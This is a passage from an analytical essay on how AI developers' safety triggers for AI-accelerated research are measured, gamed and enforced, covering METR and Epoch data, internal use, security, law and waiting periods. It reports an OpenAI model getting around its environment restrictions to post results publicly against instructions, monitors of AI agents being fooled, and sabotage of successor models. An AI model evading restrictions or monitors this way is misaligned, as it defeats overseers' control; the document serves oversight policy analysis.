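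Epoch did not attribute this acceleration to AI doing research. It came with changes that included more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer. A human advance in method can evidently coincide with a steeper trend that lasts more than a year. METR's baseline already covers the first year or so of reasoning models, so the same change is unlikely to explain all of the later doubling. But the baseline also includes months before those models had spread, when progress was slower. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low, in which case the doubling is partly a recovery from a slow start.

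Both findings also concern tasks with answers that are easy to check. Epoch's fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, so it could have missed a change. Still, a developer that has doubled its pace on checkable tasks may be improving more slowly at the open-ended judgment that research needs. A doubled benchmark slope would then be a poor match for a threshold about overall capabilities.

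METR might equally have set its figure too low. It saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the real-world effects of Anthropic's models.

The writer Ramez Naam read the evidence differently in September 2026, arguing that automation had increased but progress had not kept accelerating. This is compatible with METR's result, because the benchmark data show one change of slope around October 2025, and a developer can move to a faster steady pace without runaway acceleration. If the pace stays steady while Claude leads more and more of Anthropic's research, that would suggest the remaining human work or the supply of chips is limiting progress.

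But it was too early in September to conclude that the rate had stopped rising. In the illustrative example, an increase from 2x to 3x would add another 14 points a year to the slope, so it would take about six months to detect, as the first doubling did. Anthropic finished at least one of the models in METR's data in September or October, and any effect of that model on research would not appear in the scores until its successors were finished.

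## How choices about internal use move the trigger

Even if a developer could measure its pace of progress perfectly, the result would depend on how much it uses its own models. A finished model has a certain potential acceleration, and the developer decides how much of that potential to use. In the simplest version,

observed speed-up = 1 + u × (potential speed-up − 1),

where u is the share of the possible gain that the developer achieves, from 0 to 1. This is not the same as the share of its computing power that it gives to the model. A developer would probably start with the most valuable research tasks, so it might get a fifth of the gain from much less than a fifth of the computing power.

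### Two developers with the same model

Suppose developers A and B finish identical models on the same day, each able to make research 2.5 times as fast. A runs its model across all of its research and gets the full 2.5x. B uses most of its computing power to serve customers, so it gets a fifth of the possible gain and stays at 1.3x. Both have a trigger that requires a 12-month average of 2x and need five months to decide on and install safeguards, as in the earlier examples.

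Developer A's trigger fires in month 8, while Developer B's would never fire if nothing changed. But in month 13, Developer B decides that research is worth more than sales and moves its computing power to research in a week. Its pace jumps to 2.5x, but its 12-month average takes another seven months to reach 2x because it still includes many months at 1.3x.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
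| Pace until month 13 | 2.5x | 1.3x |
| Pace after month 13 | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| Trigger fires | month 8 | month 20 |
| Safeguards start | month 13 | month 25 |
| Time at 2.5x without the safeguards | 13 months | 12 months |

Developer B runs at full speed without the safeguards for almost as long as Developer A, even though it had the model for more than a year beforehand. If its trigger had depended on the model's capabilities, Developer B could have had the safeguards ready before it moved any computing power.

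A forecast would not necessarily help, because a developer's forecast of its own pace depends on its plans. If Developer B planned to keep serving customers, it would have no reason to expect a doubling. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) suggests that developers also predict how fast they would progress if they "went all out" on improving capabilities. For Developer B, that prediction would have been 2.5x from the start.

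The week is a strong assumption, because researchers who had hardly used the model would need longer to change how they work. A week is more plausible if they already use the model well and lack only the computing power to use it more.

As models improve, they set off a 2x trigger at a lower level of use. A developer can get up to two thirds of the gain from a 2.5x model before its pace reaches 2x, but only a quarter of the gain from a 5x model. If it stays below 2x with the 5x model, though, it could speed up much more by increasing its use than it could with the 2.5x model.

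### How quickly developers have changed internal use

OpenAI changed its internal use of models several times in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model got around restrictions on its working environment and did other things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that examines whole sessions instead of single actions. OpenAI then restored limited access, several weeks before it disclosed the episode on July 20, but did not say how long the pause had lasted.

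Later that month, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided about each workload separately.

OpenAI decided just as quickly to pause any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on August 7, the day after the company concluded that the model might be Critical. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, resuming on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

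OpenAI made these decisions because of what its models could do or had done, without waiting to measure an acceleration. The decisions are good evidence that a developer can reduce internal use within a day, but weaker evidence about how fast use can rise, because OpenAI was holding work back until its safeguards improved. A developer without that concern could increase internal use faster. OpenAI's new security standards also brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

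Pauses like these can keep a trigger from firing even when nobody intends that. A developer that works at 2.1x its old pace, but spends two months of the year back at the old pace, averages only about 1.9x, even though its model is as capable as it was before the pause.

### Why a developer might use its models little

A developer's reason for low internal use affects how suddenly that use could rise and whether safeguards would be ready when it did. The speeds below are rough guesses.

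| Reason for low use | What would raise it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | Safeguards that satisfy the developer | Once the safeguards are ready |
| Scarce computing power | More chips, or models that cost less to run | Days to months |
| Commercial priorities | Weaker demand, or a decision to favor research | Days |
| Habit | Practice and better tools | Months |
| Avoiding the trigger | A decision that faster research is worth the safeguards | Days |

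Caution is the safest of these reasons for limiting internal use because a cautious developer adds safeguards before increasing use. If the reason is commercial priorities, use could increase before the safeguards are in place, and Developer B's executives could change those priorities in one meeting.

Several reasons can apply at once. For example, safeguards can make computing power scarcer. OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, so a team with a fixed budget could run about a sixth less agent work.

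There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has kept internal use low to avoid a trigger. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI's threshold on several grounds but does not accuse the company of this. Anthropic's conduct suggests it is not avoiding its trigger, since its staff use Claude heavily and it declared its threshold met based on a forecast when it could have waited for more data.

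Avoiding Anthropic's trigger would also do a developer more harm than good. Amodei called a six-week training delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reported. Keeping its best model out of its research for a year would set a developer back far more than the extra record-keeping and monitoring would.

The incentive is stronger at OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a halt. A developer could avoid the halt just by keeping its pace slightly below 5x. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator, according to the same post.

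### When holding back makes development safer

Developer B's slower pace has a safety benefit. In its first year with the model, Developer B makes 3.6 months of extra progress, while Developer A makes 18. If a new generation took five months at the old pace, Developer B would produce one about every four months and Developer A every two. A three-month safety study would end before Developer B's next model arrived, but a month after Developer A's did.

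If the danger is progress that outruns oversight, Developer B has reduced that danger. Its trigger correctly stays unfired, because the condition that would make the safeguards necessary does not exist. A trigger based on the model's potential would treat the two developers alike, and if it required a halt, it would stop a company that had already slowed down. It would also remove a reason to hold back, since the developer would face the same requirements however little it used the model.

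Another advantage of observed acceleration is that it reflects what a developer uses its models for. When OpenAI moved its Astra workloads to more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. Davidson suggests that a developer with very capable models use more than twice as much computing power to run them on alignment as on improving capabilities, although he is less sure of this than of his other proposals. A developer that did so could use its models heavily while its capabilities advanced only a little faster. A measure of capability progress would reflect this, unlike a count of hours worked by agents.

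The argument is weaker if the restraint might not last. If Anthropic has a model past its research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Davidson proposes that developers publish a speed limit, based on how fast they could safely improve their models. This could reassure competitors who might otherwise feel they had to rush. But he would let a developer exceed the limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, or write a new policy with a higher limit.

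A speed limit would still restrain a developer more dependably than a decision to favor customers, because the developer would have to change a public promise before it sped up. Developer B could also promise not to expand its internal use past a stated level until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and it could require another before any large increase in use. With such a rule, Developer B would keep the benefit of its slow pace and avoid the risk of spending a year at 2.5x before its safeguards were ready.

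### Stolen weights

Limiting internal use does not protect against theft. A thief who copies Developer B's model gets its potential acceleration of 2.5x, even though Developer B recorded only 1.3x. What the thief achieves with the model depends on the thief's own chips and researchers.

Davidson is particularly concerned that a state could steal the weights to speed up its own AI development. If that state were not cautious, coordinating a worldwide pause could become extremely difficult. Developer B therefore needs about as much security as Developer A, from the day the model is finished. It may need more, because serving many customers can mean keeping copies of the weights on more machines.

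In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says a developer at the research threshold should make a strong argument that theft of the weights will not make even teams backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. But Developer B does not meet the acceleration part of that threshold while it runs at 1.3x and expects to stay there, so a different trigger would have to require this security. Anthropic recommends roughly the same level for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, and a model as capable at research as Developer B's might meet that threshold.

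OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, which requires stronger security, depends on a model's "impact". OpenAI does not specify whether this means the impact the model has had or would have if every researcher used it. Developer B might escape the requirement if only past impact counted. For security, potential impact is the more sensible reading, because someone who stole the model could use it as much as their computing power allowed.

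### A sudden increase in use

Davidson's proposal illustrates why observed acceleration gives little protection against a sudden increase. He considers an AI dangerous if it could triple the pace of a developer's software progress, which includes better algorithms and data but not more computing power. One of his warning signs is an observed doubling. He would have the developer pause if it made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI, unless strong protections were already in place.

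At Developer B's pace, this warning would come ten and a half months after the company moved its computing power. Davidson would accept a shorter measurement, one year's progress in six months, if AI was highly likely to be the cause, which would reduce the wait to three and a half months. He acknowledges that an observed doubling is not an effective warning if progress accelerates very suddenly, so he adds a test of whether a model can do AI research tasks on its own. Developer B could run such a test while its researchers were still using the model very little.

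Developer B could use the year at 1.3x to build safeguards, and a careful company would. But a trigger based only on observed acceleration doesn't require the company to start building them during that year.

### Sabotage by a model in limited use

A model can damage research without speeding it up. One that does only 5% of a developer's research could still write the code that grades the next model's answers. Davidson writes that the threat of a misaligned AI "poisoning" the development of its successors begins well before AI significantly accelerates progress, and he recommends strengthening protections as AI contributes more to development.

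OpenAI's long-horizon model gives a mild example of how far a model's work can spread under limited use. OpenAI had asked it to improve the training of a small language model for a public benchmark and to post the results only on the company's Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public submission, after spending about an hour finding a way past its restrictions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited the model's work. The improvement was useful and was not sabotage. But a harmful change could have spread in the same way, and OpenAI's overall pace of research would have given no warning.

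Limited use reduces this danger, because a model has fewer chances to do harm and people can watch it more closely. OpenAI was able to identify the problems and pause access because the deployment was limited and monitored. The tests before deployment had missed these failures, so they would have stayed hidden if staff had not used the model at all. A small amount of closely monitored use may therefore be safer than a long period without any use followed by a large release to researchers.

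A trigger for sabotage should take use into account by considering how much access and trust the model has. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Its regular Risk Reports must also cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish a new analysis within 30 days. This requirement could apply while Anthropic's research acceleration was still 1.3x.

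## What happens when a developer does not measure

Outsiders can test what a released model can do, but it is much harder for them to check whether research has sped up, because most of the evidence is in the developer's records of unreleased models, training runs, staffing and the origin of each improvement. If the developer never analyzes those records, nobody can establish that its research has doubled in pace, and a trigger that requires an observed doubling will not fire.

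Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate. METR still accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from months of public use, which had produced no credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. Public use of a model reveals much less about how fast its developer's research is going. Outsiders can follow the scores of released models, but those arrive late and do not show what caused a change.

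### What developers have promised to measure

Anthropic has promised regular Risk Reports, for which it must reach a view on its research threshold, but it does not have to measure the pace of research in any particular way. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether it has passed a threshold. A benchmark trend, a staff survey or a written argument could each meet the requirement.

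Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. At least 200 employees see the full report, and Anthropic must disclose any redactions in the public version. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

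Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. An unmeasured speed-up would therefore not trigger the review most likely to discover it. But the Trust can request a review at any time, and Anthropic invited METR to investigate months before declaring the threshold met.

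OpenAI writes that its framework "sets thresholds we can measure", but it has not said how it would measure its lagging indicator. It gives no metric for deciding whether a later generation is as large an improvement as the step from o1 to o3, and no schedule for checking the pace. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is even harder to measure against because it has no speed-up factor.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires a safeguard when a measurement of pace is missing or inconclusive. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic missed a deadline for a different kind of test, finishing a round of capability evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months so that its teams would not have to rush. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also allowed more time between them.

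### Showing a speed-up or ruling it out

A developer could apply safeguards once it has shown that its research has passed the threshold, or it could apply them unless it has ruled that out. The choice matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. The table below uses a 2x threshold and a 95% standard of proof. METR's estimate for Anthropic is real, and the other two ranges are invented.

| Evidence | Safeguards if the speed-up must be shown | Safeguards unless it is ruled out |
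|---|---|---|
| No measurement | No | Yes |
| 1.3x (range 1.0x to 1.7x) | No | No |
| METR's 1.9x (range 1.5x to 2.8x) | No | Yes |
| 2.6x (range 2.1x to 3.3x) | Yes | Yes |

If safeguards apply only when a developer shows the speed-up, it can avoid them by not measuring. Requiring the developer to rule out the speed-up instead gives it a reason to measure well, because a narrower range of estimates could free it from safeguards it does not need.

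But ruling out a doubling takes time, even for a developer whose research has not sped up at all. In the earlier example of noisy benchmark scores, with one new model a month, such a developer would need about five months of data. A developer whose true pace was 1.5x would need about eight months, and one at 1.9x would need about two years. If the safeguard halted development, the developer would have no new models to test and might never collect the data it needed to resume. Requiring developers to rule out a doubling therefore makes more sense for safeguards that let research continue, such as monitoring and record-keeping.

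Anthropic's current threshold combines the two approaches. It requires the company to observe or expect the doubling, but only requires that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it. This division is sensible because the cause is harder to establish than the pace.

In Astra's case, OpenAI paused work because it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Its lagging indicator for self-improvement is less strict, because somebody must first find that the acceleration has happened.

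### Anthropic's attempt to rule out a threshold

Anthropic's older policy came close to requiring it to rule out a threshold, because it could deploy a model without stronger safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. When Anthropic concluded on February 10, 2026, that Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level research threshold, it wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult".

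Most of Anthropic's automated tests were no longer useful because its models scored too close to the maximum. The company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five people initially answered something else, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It said they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to METR, 15 people ended up below 50% and one never answered the question directly.

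If all 15 respondents had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have had the same result. The survey could show that they thought the model was probably below the threshold, but this is much weaker than ruling out that the model had reached it. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

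Anthropic also published its promised sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, so it did not rely on this judgment alone. The report covered much the same subject as the document on misalignment risks that the company would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold, so a wrong judgment would have reduced safety only a little. This approach would be harder to use when the required safeguard is a halt, since few developers would stop work over a threshold they had probably not reached.

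Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the new version dropped both the entry-level threshold and the promise to produce that document. Anthropic now considers its research threshold met "if we determine" that the conditions hold, so the burden of proof moves toward showing a speed-up. One of its reasons for the rewrite was that the old policy discouraged honesty. Crossing a threshold could bring very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

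The evidence soon proved ambiguous under the new wording too. In its August risk report, Anthropic again found that it had not reached a doubling, but wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment", as SiliconANGLE reported. According to Webull, Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had stopped registering improvements in its models. Losing a good test would have made stronger safeguards harder to avoid under the old policy, but under the new one it made it harder to support a finding that the threshold had been met, except on a forecast like the one Anthropic used in November.

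### Choices that change the result

A developer that does measure still has to choose what to compare. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's threshold definitions have become more specific, but several choices remain open at Anthropic or OpenAI. Each of these could move a result across a 2x or 5x threshold without anyone falsifying data:

- **Baseline years.** Suppose a developer's benchmark scores rose by 10 points a year in 2022 and 2023, by 14 in 2024 and 2025, and now rise by 27. Its speed-up is 1.9x against the later period but 2.7x against the earlier one.
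- **Measurement window.** A short window can put a recent burst of progress above 2x while the 12-month average stays below it.
- **Index.** Epoch's April 2026 comparison found a clear acceleration on three measures and none on a fourth, WeirdML.
- **Definition of a generation.** Suppose OpenAI produced six models in 24 weeks, each about half as large an improvement as the step from o1 to o3. If every model counts as a generation, the pace is one every four weeks, or 5x. If only a full-sized step counts, it is one every eight weeks, or 2.5x.

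What counts as acceleration caused by AI also depends on how the developer defines it. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not consider its threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of research, but AI kept it at the old level. Research would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold would not be crossed.

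Anthropic reasons that, in such a case, the trend may continue because other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution. That reasoning suits a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But if the shortage ended, the pace could jump to 2x almost immediately, and this part of the policy would have given the company no earlier warning.

The change took effect on July 8, a week before the cutoff date for the August risk report, but it probably did not decide that report's conclusion. According to Webull, Anthropic also did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, so it would not have met the threshold under the other reading either.

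A developer could prevent most disputes of this kind by settling its choices before it sees the data and publishing results for several reasonable alternatives. Business Today reported that OpenAI has proposed international standards that would include "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such standards would also make it easier to compare one developer's speed-up with another's.

### Outside evaluators

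According to the LessWrong critic of OpenAI's framework, the GPT-5.5 system card listed two outside evaluators for biology and three for cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has since evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before deployment. Such a test can help show whether a model could do research, but not how much OpenAI's own research has sped up. There appears to be no published outside measurement of OpenAI's research pace comparable to METR's work at Anthropic.

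Outside access to Anthropic has improved considerably. When METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication and a right to redact, but used neither. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that by October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

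Evaluators inside a company can find problems that outsiders cannot see. Earlier in the year, a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR added that also monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately.

But embedded evaluators may not measure acceleration. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists their intended tasks as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess the alignment of models and training processes. METR also studied the pace of research, but another evaluator might not, or might lack the access to do so.

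Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to measuring research acceleration than to most safety testing. NDTV reported that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks. The best evidence of a research speed-up is often the new methods themselves, which a developer has strong reasons to hide, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also excludes model architecture. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which may make an evaluator reluctant to insist on a measurement the company does not want.

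### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state summaries of any such assessments, normally every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or very large financial damage, so a developer could report that its internal use posed little catastrophic risk without calculating how much AI had sped up its research.

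California can fine a large developer that does not follow the framework it publishes under the state's law. But Anthropic handles these legal requirements in separate documents, and OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's act and the European Union's code of practice. A developer that breaks a promise in its voluntary safety framework therefore does not automatically break the law.

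New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but a rise in the pace of research is not in itself an incident. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups both acts with Illinois SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Transparency requirements help outsiders hold a developer to its promises, but they do little to make it measure something it never promised to measure.

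The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider as sources of systemic risk. Developers that sign the code report on their models to the EU's AI Office. Because this entry covers what a model could do, a developer can comply without measuring how much its own research has sped up.

Williams and Freund consider the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what California's quarterly reports and the EU code require. Adding an estimate of the pace of research to those reports would therefore take little extra paperwork, but producing a good estimate would be difficult.

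Both companies have proposed going further. In June 2026, Anthropic called for compulsory outside testing that would cover automated research, and for a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that the risk assessments Amodei proposed in November would apply before a new frontier model is trained and again when a company begins using it internally. OpenAI's September proposal comes closest to a duty to measure, because it includes common measurements of progress related to recursive self-improvement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). National governments would decide whether to make them law.

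### Why a harsh default could backfire

Developers have published much about their research that no law required, including some unflattering figures. OpenAI disclosed that people had to step in on more than half of its agents' longer successful tasks. Anthropic reported how quickly Claude was taking over its research, and METR was free to write that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. These disclosures are good evidence that neither company is simply avoiding measurement. But a company can stop publishing such figures whenever they become inconvenient, which is when outsiders would most need them.

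Measurement is also immature and, as METR's 11-week investigation showed, time-consuming. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that developing mature methods for managing AI risk could easily take decades, so companies should make rough commitments early and keep improving them. He suggests that critics judge a commitment less by its rigor than by how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions. Karnofsky later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so he has a stake in this approach. By his standard, Anthropic has done fairly well, since it revised its research threshold twice within five months of that version and explained why. OpenAI has done worse, because it has left the main terms of its lagging indicator undefined since April 2025.

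If a developer had to halt unless it could rule out a speed-up, it would have a strong incentive to produce a reassuring number, even a poor one. It could choose a favorable baseline or index, or ask its staff a question that allows only coarse answers. Anthropic surveyed 16 people under a policy that required it to show its models were far from the threshold, and METR's criticisms show how weak such evidence can be. The threat of a halt could therefore lead developers to replace missing measurements with misleading ones.

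A milder default would avoid much of this problem. It could require a developer without an adequate measurement by a fixed date to give an outside evaluator access to its records and to keep detailed logs of its models' research work. Neither step would stop development, and both would help produce the missing evidence. The developer could reserve stricter safeguards for cases where the evaluator also failed to rule out a doubling or the company refused access.

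## Triggers that fire before a speed-up is observed

Even a developer that never measures its pace of research knows when it has finished training a model, and it can test that model on a set of research tasks the same day. Safeguards triggered by the end of training, or by the results of such tests, can start months before a speed-up appears in any trend. But the speed-up may never come, and the developer will then have adopted safeguards it did not need.

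### Tests of research ability

Davidson's March 2025 proposal pairs an observed doubling of software progress with a test of what a model can do by itself. He wants a warning before AI could triple the pace. At triple the pace, a developer that used to halve the computing power needed for training every year would halve it every four months, an eightfold gain in a year. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra computing power, and expects that tripling the pace would take AI able to automate more than 75% of research tasks.

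For the test, he suggests ten tasks from AI research and development. A developer could argue that a model unable to do five of them on its own won't speed up research significantly, even if it raises the pace by 50%. The test only has to be easy enough that a model capable of tripling the pace could not plausibly fail it, so it doesn't have to measure the speed-up accurately. Developers could start with basic tasks and write harder ones as models came close to passing. They would also have to give the model the best available tools, because a poor setup makes a model look weaker than it is.

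Amdahl's law gives some support to the cutoff of five tasks, since AI that helps with only half of the work can at most double the pace. If AI speeds up the work it helps with tenfold, that work has to be about 74% of the total to triple the overall pace, which is close to Davidson's figure.

The table below applies the proposal to the earlier example of a gradual rise. In that example, the pace of software progress climbs from 1x to 3x over 12 months, and the developer needs five months to decide and install safeguards.

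| Trigger | Fires | Safeguards start | Baseline progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the day the model is available | month 0 | month 5 | 7.1 months |
| 1.5x average over 12 months | month 8.5 | month 13.5 | 28.5 months |
| 2x average over 6 months | month 9 | month 14 | 30 months |
| 2x average over 12 months | month 12 | month 17 | 39 months |
| 2x average over 18 months | month 15 | month 20 | 48 months |

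Davidson considers a 3x pace dangerous. Even when the pace takes a year to climb that high, his main measurement, the 18-month average, doesn't register a doubling until three months after the pace reaches 3x. His six-month alternative registers it three months before that point. The test does much better than either, provided that the model passes it.

A model might fail such a test and still speed up research substantially. A model that can finish only four of the ten tasks alone may do most of every task with a researcher's help. Tripling the pace of research this way would probably be difficult, so the test could still serve Davidson's purpose, but it would be a poor replacement for a 2x trigger.

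The test could also raise a false alarm. If a model passed but seemed unlikely to speed up research much, Davidson suggests that the developer could pause, give a few employees access to the model, and use a randomized trial and a survey to find out how much more they got done with it. If the developer then decided to go on, it would review that decision every month for six months and write a new test for when to pause again. Davidson presents this as a rough research note and has limited confidence in it.

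### A limit on task length

A critic of OpenAI's framework proposed a simpler test on LessWrong in May 2026. Developers would halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, reached two months. A good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An independent body would measure the time horizon. The critic admits that two months is somewhat arbitrary and cares more about setting a concrete limit in advance.

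The limit is specific, and outsiders could check whether a model had reached it, which they could not do with OpenAI's own test for a superhuman research scientist. But when a model would reach it is very uncertain. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. Getting there from METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 would take 4.8 doublings, or about 17 months at one doubling every 3.5 months. The estimate's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the same calculation gives any date from October 2026 to November 2027. The critic expected to have about two years, which fits better if the two months include nights and weekends.

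METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The proposed limit is about 20 times higher, so those tasks could not have shown whether a model crossed it this autumn. To detect a crossing, METR would have to build a set of much longer tasks and measure how long skilled people take to do them. Until those tasks exist, a developer could use a lower limit, such as a full working day, but current models passed that long ago.

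### Lower thresholds

OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is meant to start preparations for Critical. It is based on how much a model helps individual researchers, so it can be reached well before the pace of progress changes much. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff reported a median gain in output of about 4x, seven months before METR finished its investigation, which found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled. A threshold for researcher uplift could have fired that spring, although it would have relied on a survey.

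A lower threshold helps only if the developer does the preparation tied to it. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define each level of safeguards before it reached the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3, without fully defining the fourth, ASL-4. Its policy had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised to define before training ASL-3 models. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. By the time Anthropic reached the lower threshold, it had replaced the promise that would have made that threshold useful as a warning.

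A developer could also lower the threshold for observed acceleration. In the table above, a trigger set at a 1.5x average fires three and a half months sooner than one set at 2x. But in the earlier example of noisy benchmark scores, it took about nine months to distinguish a rise to 1.5x from chance, compared with six for a doubling. Most of the time gained would therefore be taken up by confirming that the smaller rise was real.

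### Safety margins and forecasts

Anthropic's 2023 policy also included a safety margin. The company aimed to design warning tests that would fire while a model had at most a sixth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) needed to reach the dangerous level. It planned to run the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next.

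This works only if someone knows what a model will score when it has a sixth of the effective compute needed for a dangerous ability. To know that, Anthropic would have had to predict how the ability grows with effective compute, and some abilities appear with little warning. Its models also improved through better tools and later training, and those gains are hard to measure as compute. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and relied instead on judging whether a model was "sufficiently far away," which later proved hard for Opus 4.6.

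A margin in effective compute has another weakness as a warning of faster research, because it gives less time the faster research goes. If baseline progress is a ninefold gain in effective compute each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of its current threshold, a sixfold margin lasts as follows:

| Pace of progress | Time to use up a sixfold margin |
|---|---|
| 1x | 9.8 months |
| 2x | 4.9 months |
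| 3x | 3.3 months |
| 5x | 2.0 months |

To keep 9.8 months of warning at 3x, the developer would need a margin of 6³, or 216. A developer that takes five months to decide and install safeguards would already be late at 2x. Setting the margin in months and recalculating it whenever the pace changes would be better, but that requires measuring the pace.

A trigger based on a forecast avoids fixed margins. Anthropic relied on a forecast in November, and a correct one could in principle come as early as any test. But forecasts of this acceleration were too low. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. If Anthropic had asked these well-informed people whether to expect a doubling, they would have said no, and a trigger based on their forecasts would not have fired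 before METR's measurements came in.

### A waiting period for every new model

A waiting period begins when training ends, so it does not require a forecast or a research test. In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed that the law keep a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities from improving its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially.

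Anthropic's own version, a 14-day waiting period, was a plan at that point. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage stating that the company "will adopt, as an experiment" a short waiting period, with no start date. The wait would apply to each new model that advances the frontier of capabilities. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next.

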